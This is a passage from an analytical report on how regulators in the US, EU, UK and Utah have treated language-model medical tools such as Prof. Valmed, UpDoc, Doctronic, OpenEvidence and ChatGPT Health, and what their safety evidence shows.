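Evidence of this kind is missing for the cited reference tools that many doctors now use. Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman replied, in effect, that nobody expects this of a reference work. That is a fair defense of OpenEvidence and UpToDate, but a wrong dose in a reference can still injure a patient, and none of the trials described here measured how often that happens.

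They also do not isolate the effect of the citation itself. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Randomly assigning these combinations would show whether citations make physicians more likely to reject wrong answers or to accept them.

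## What regulators have allowed

Trials have not settled whether these tools make patients healthier, but regulators have had to decide which ones companies may sell. Their decisions show that fabrication no longer keeps language models out of medicine entirely. But in the clearest cases, either the model worked from vetted sources, or ordinary software or a doctor made the medical decision. Most chatbots that answer any medical question have never gone through such a review.

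### Approval for a stated purpose

A company that applies to sell a medical device must state who will use it, on which patients and for what purpose. The regulator assesses the evidence for that intended use. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an insulin app called UpDoc, for example, it told the company that a major change in the intended use would need a new application.

This suits a closed system, because a narrow purpose gives testers a definite set of questions to sample, which an open chatbot does not.

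The stated purpose also determines whether a product is a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the federal drug and device statute excludes software for clinicians if it meets four conditions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's data or a guideline, support a clinician's decision, and let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

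The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the agency now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A tool that told a doctor not to reduce the tramadol dose for a patient with a creatinine clearance of 52 might now qualify. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) reports that the FDA kept its oversight of software that replaces clinical judgment or affects time-critical care.

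Two of the requirements favor closed designs. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that diagnostic recommendations must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources". Doctors must also be able to check a recommendation, and a retrieval system can show them the passage behind its answer, whereas a model that answers from memory has none to show. But the law requires only that doctors be able to check, and in the dermatology experiment, physicians who did check often accepted wrong answers because a cited passage seemed to support them.

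### Prof. Valmed's certificate

Prof. Valmed, the German retrieval tool in the breast cancer comparison, helps clinicians choose diagnoses and treatments. In April 2025, the German technology association VDE announced in *Medical co-pilot* (2025) that Prof. Valmed was the first AI tool for clinical decision support to receive European certification in risk class IIb. VDE is not a neutral source, because it advised on the application and co-founded the organization that developed the software.

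Class IIb covers medium- to high-risk products such as ventilators and infusion pumps, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. Before a company can put one on the European market, a notified body, which is an independent testing organization, must audit the company and examine its technical documents. The process took 18 months for Prof. Valmed.

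Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, a consultancy's account of a webinar with the founders, describes how the system searches 2.5 million selected documents, including guidelines and handbooks, along with PubMed and Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence. GPT-4 then writes the answer. Heinz Wiendl, a co-founder, said the company used the model only for its "conversational and the combinatorial power", not as a source of medical knowledge. Despite that intention, GPT-4 still writes the sentences, so the usual errors of retrieval systems remain possible. PubMed also indexes a great deal of weak research, so this corpus is much less selective than a set of guidelines.

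The company tested the tool in three stages. It asked the same questions repeatedly to see whether the answers were consistent, compared the tool with board-certified specialists, and had medical professionals from different backgrounds try it. Hardian Health reports about 900 questions and a "safety index" of 0.26, which it interprets as a very low risk of harm. It doesn't give the scale of the index or the number of wrong answers, so its result can't be compared with those of other studies. Even if none of 900 separate questions had produced a serious error, the true rate could be about 1 in 300.

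The certificate is therefore good evidence that an outside body examined a language-model product and accepted its risks for a stated use. It does not establish how often the tool hallucinates or whether it is more accurate than uncertified ones. The breast cancer specialists rated the tool well below ChatGPT for safety.

### A model that talks and a calculator that sets the dose

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, gives the model a much smaller role. The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and its maker describes it as the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

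The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains how the app works. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the next dose from the doctor's settings. The app supports 14 insulin products. The company may add newly approved ones without another application, but the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

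In this design a language model cannot invent a dose, but it could give the calculator the wrong facts. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, describes this as the main remaining danger. If a patient says her blood sugar was "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the calculator would correctly calculate a dose for 150 instead of 115.

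The clearance doesn't show how often that happens. The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator, and its summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company did have to show that patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

The FDA's summary never mentions a language model either. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none with generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. That seems to contradict UpDoc's claim, but both statements could be true if the FDA considers only the dose calculator cleared. Innolitics also points out that the product UpDoc announced in June 2026 may not be identical to the one cleared in December. In either case, UpDoc's clearance is weak evidence that the FDA trusts a language model with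 medical decisions.

### Renewing prescriptions from a fixed list

Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's existing prescription. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot prescribe a new drug or change the treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 common drugs, which leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

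A fixed list of drugs stops the system from renewing an opioid or a drug that does not exist, but it does not supply missing facts about the patient. Doctronic relies on a record of which prescriptions the patient has filled. That record may not show that she has since developed kidney disease or become pregnant, so a renewal that matches it can still be dangerous.

The Office decided not to require access to the patient's full medical record. It argued that pharmacists in most states can already supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, and that by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider whose records the system could obtain. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and note the reason if they decline. The Office acknowledged that the comparison with pharmacists is imperfect, because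 a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and because recent test results matter most in long-term illness.

The Office also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record mattered most, but its own proposals for drugs still on the list weaken that argument.

| Drug on the list | Main concern | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Risks of heart-rhythm drugs | Remove it |
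| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Bleeding | Ask about bleeding, other drugs and planned procedures before each refill; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Effects on blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands | No automatic renewal of short courses; physician visits for long-term use |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Disturbed blood salts | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at about three months |

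In the first phase, a physician must authorize every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with about 6 or 7 renewals per 100 requests, which would have gone through without their review. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

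About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A physician was reviewing every request, so this record reflects the system and the physician together and can't show what would happen in a later phase without that review.

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board still asked the state to suspend the pilot, and said it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The American College of Physicians also objected, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

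The pilot also raised the question of who is accountable. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

In March 2026 Utah signed a second agreement, which lets Legion Health's chatbot renew prescriptions for a limited set of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The chatbot cannot diagnose, start treatment, change a dose or switch drugs, and it must pass higher-risk cases to a human, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

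### OpenEvidence on two continents

OpenEvidence became one of the most widely used AI tools in American medicine without FDA authorization. A reference tool that shows clinicians its sources may qualify for the decision-support exclusion, and if it does, it doesn't need authorization. OpenEvidence's popularity shows that doctors find it useful, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since doctors often don't open the links to its sources.

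In late April 2026 the company withdrew the service from the European Union and the United Kingdom. HLRNet's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reproduces the notice in which the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act among other rules. Some commentators took the withdrawal as proof that European law keeps useful tools from doctors.

Di Bello and Angioni (2026) are more cautious in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*. They found no complete official documentation of the cause and treat the withdrawal as a sign of friction between the company and regulators, not as proof that the Act caused it. The notice gives only the company's explanation and doesn't report that any authority had found the product unsafe. The Act doesn't apply in Britain, so it can't directly explain the withdrawal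 there. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* suggests British guidance has developed in a similar way. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, already judged in 2023 that a model marketed for medical use would probably count as a device.

Prof. Valmed's certificate shows that a retrieval system can meet the European device rules, at least with 18 months of work. OpenEvidence's absence therefore reflects the company's preference not to operate under the rules as it understood them, and is not evidence that its tool fabricates too often to be approved.

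### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on January 7, 2026. The FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, MedTech Dive reports. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) supports this arrangement and mentions that the FDA still regulates Natural Cycles, a contraception app. So a general chatbot can discuss contraception without the authorization that an app made for that purpose needs. In *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, McCarty (2026) expected professional use of the product to bring OpenAI closer to regulation.

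The first independent safety test appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers wrote 60 cases, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies, and had three physicians decide how urgently each patient needed care. They presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, for 960 conversations in all.

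ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the true emergencies. It did well on textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised the patient to wait.

The asthma answer was an error of judgment. The chatbot invented no symptom and cited no false source, so a count of hallucinations could score the answer as perfect. Giving it a guideline might not have helped, because it had already recognized the danger. A stricter design could have ordinary software display an emergency warning whenever the model reports such a sign. ChatGPT Health had a similar safeguard, an alert directing people at risk of suicide to a crisis line, but the researchers found that it appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to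 harm themselves.

The test is strong evidence that a system can be unsafe even when its statements are true, but the 52% is not a rate for ordinary users. The 960 conversations came from only 60 written cases, and the test covered a single point in time for a product that OpenAI updates often. It also doesn't show what the same patients would have done without the chatbot.

### How the FDA might test broader systems

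In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Formal rules could take years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came only well after its 2021 action plan, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

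The paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that only quotes a guideline would rank low on the first scale, and one that renewed prescriptions without a doctor would rank high. A company would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it. But Covington notes that the paper does not settle which products count as devices, which leaves the status of consumer chatbots unresolved.

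The FDA acknowledges that the range of possible questions and answers may be too large to test. It is considering a competence assessment loosely modeled on doctors' exams and supervision. GPT-4's exam scores gave little assurance in 2023, so supervised use on real cases would be more informative than another exam.

For now, an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts selected products from advance approval while their makers collect some of that evidence from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, a far more open-ended task than calculating insulin. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status, which does not authorize sales, to several tools that draft radiology reports, including one in late November 2026, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

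The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitored their products closely afterward. Whether that would be safe depends on how companies look for errors. Clinicians report very few errors, as the Brussels hospital pilot showed, so a company that relied on user complaints would miss most of them.
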